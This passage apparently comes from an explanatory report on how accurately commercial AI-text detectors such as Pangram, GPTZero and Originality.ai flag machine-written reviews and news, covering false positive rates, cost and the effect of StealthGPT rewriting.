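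Length still matters, especially below 50 words, where more than half of the Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues examined would fall. At this length, Pangram's false positive rate rose to 1.9% for Amazon reviews and 2.5% for restaurant reviews. GPTZero's rates were 3.0% and 3.3%, and it missed 8% of the machine-written Amazon reviews and 12.5% of the restaurant reviews. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. GPTZero also missed eight of the 36 short machine-written news passages and Pangram missed three, but these passages apparently come from only nine human originals, far too few for a reliable comparison with reviews.

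Vendors' own figures are much lower. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives false positive rates of 0.004% for English product reviews and 0.001% for news. A test with 200 Amazon reviews is too small to check these rates, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.004% would take about 75,000 human-written reviews with no false positives.

Price is unlikely to stop a review site from using these tools. At the average rates Jabarian and Imas report for short passages, checking a million would cost about $1,600 with Pangram and $4,000 with GPTZero. Deliberate evasion is a bigger obstacle. When the researchers put the machine texts through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to look human, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Originality.ai missed around 5% of the longer texts and up to 21% of the shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly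 all the long texts and slightly fewer of the short ones, so evasion also seems to work better on reviews than on news.

All of these machine texts come from models released by mid-2025. Epoch AI tests the same three commercial detectors on text that imitates a particular author, which is closer to what a careful faker would do, but it groups its results by how the text was produced, not by genre. Independent error rates for 2026 models that separate news from product reviews are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from the linear classifier, which recognised GPT-5.6-sol's film reviews less easily than GPT-4's but still recognised news by both models easily. If commercial detectors follow the same pattern, newer models will have widened the gap between news and reviews.
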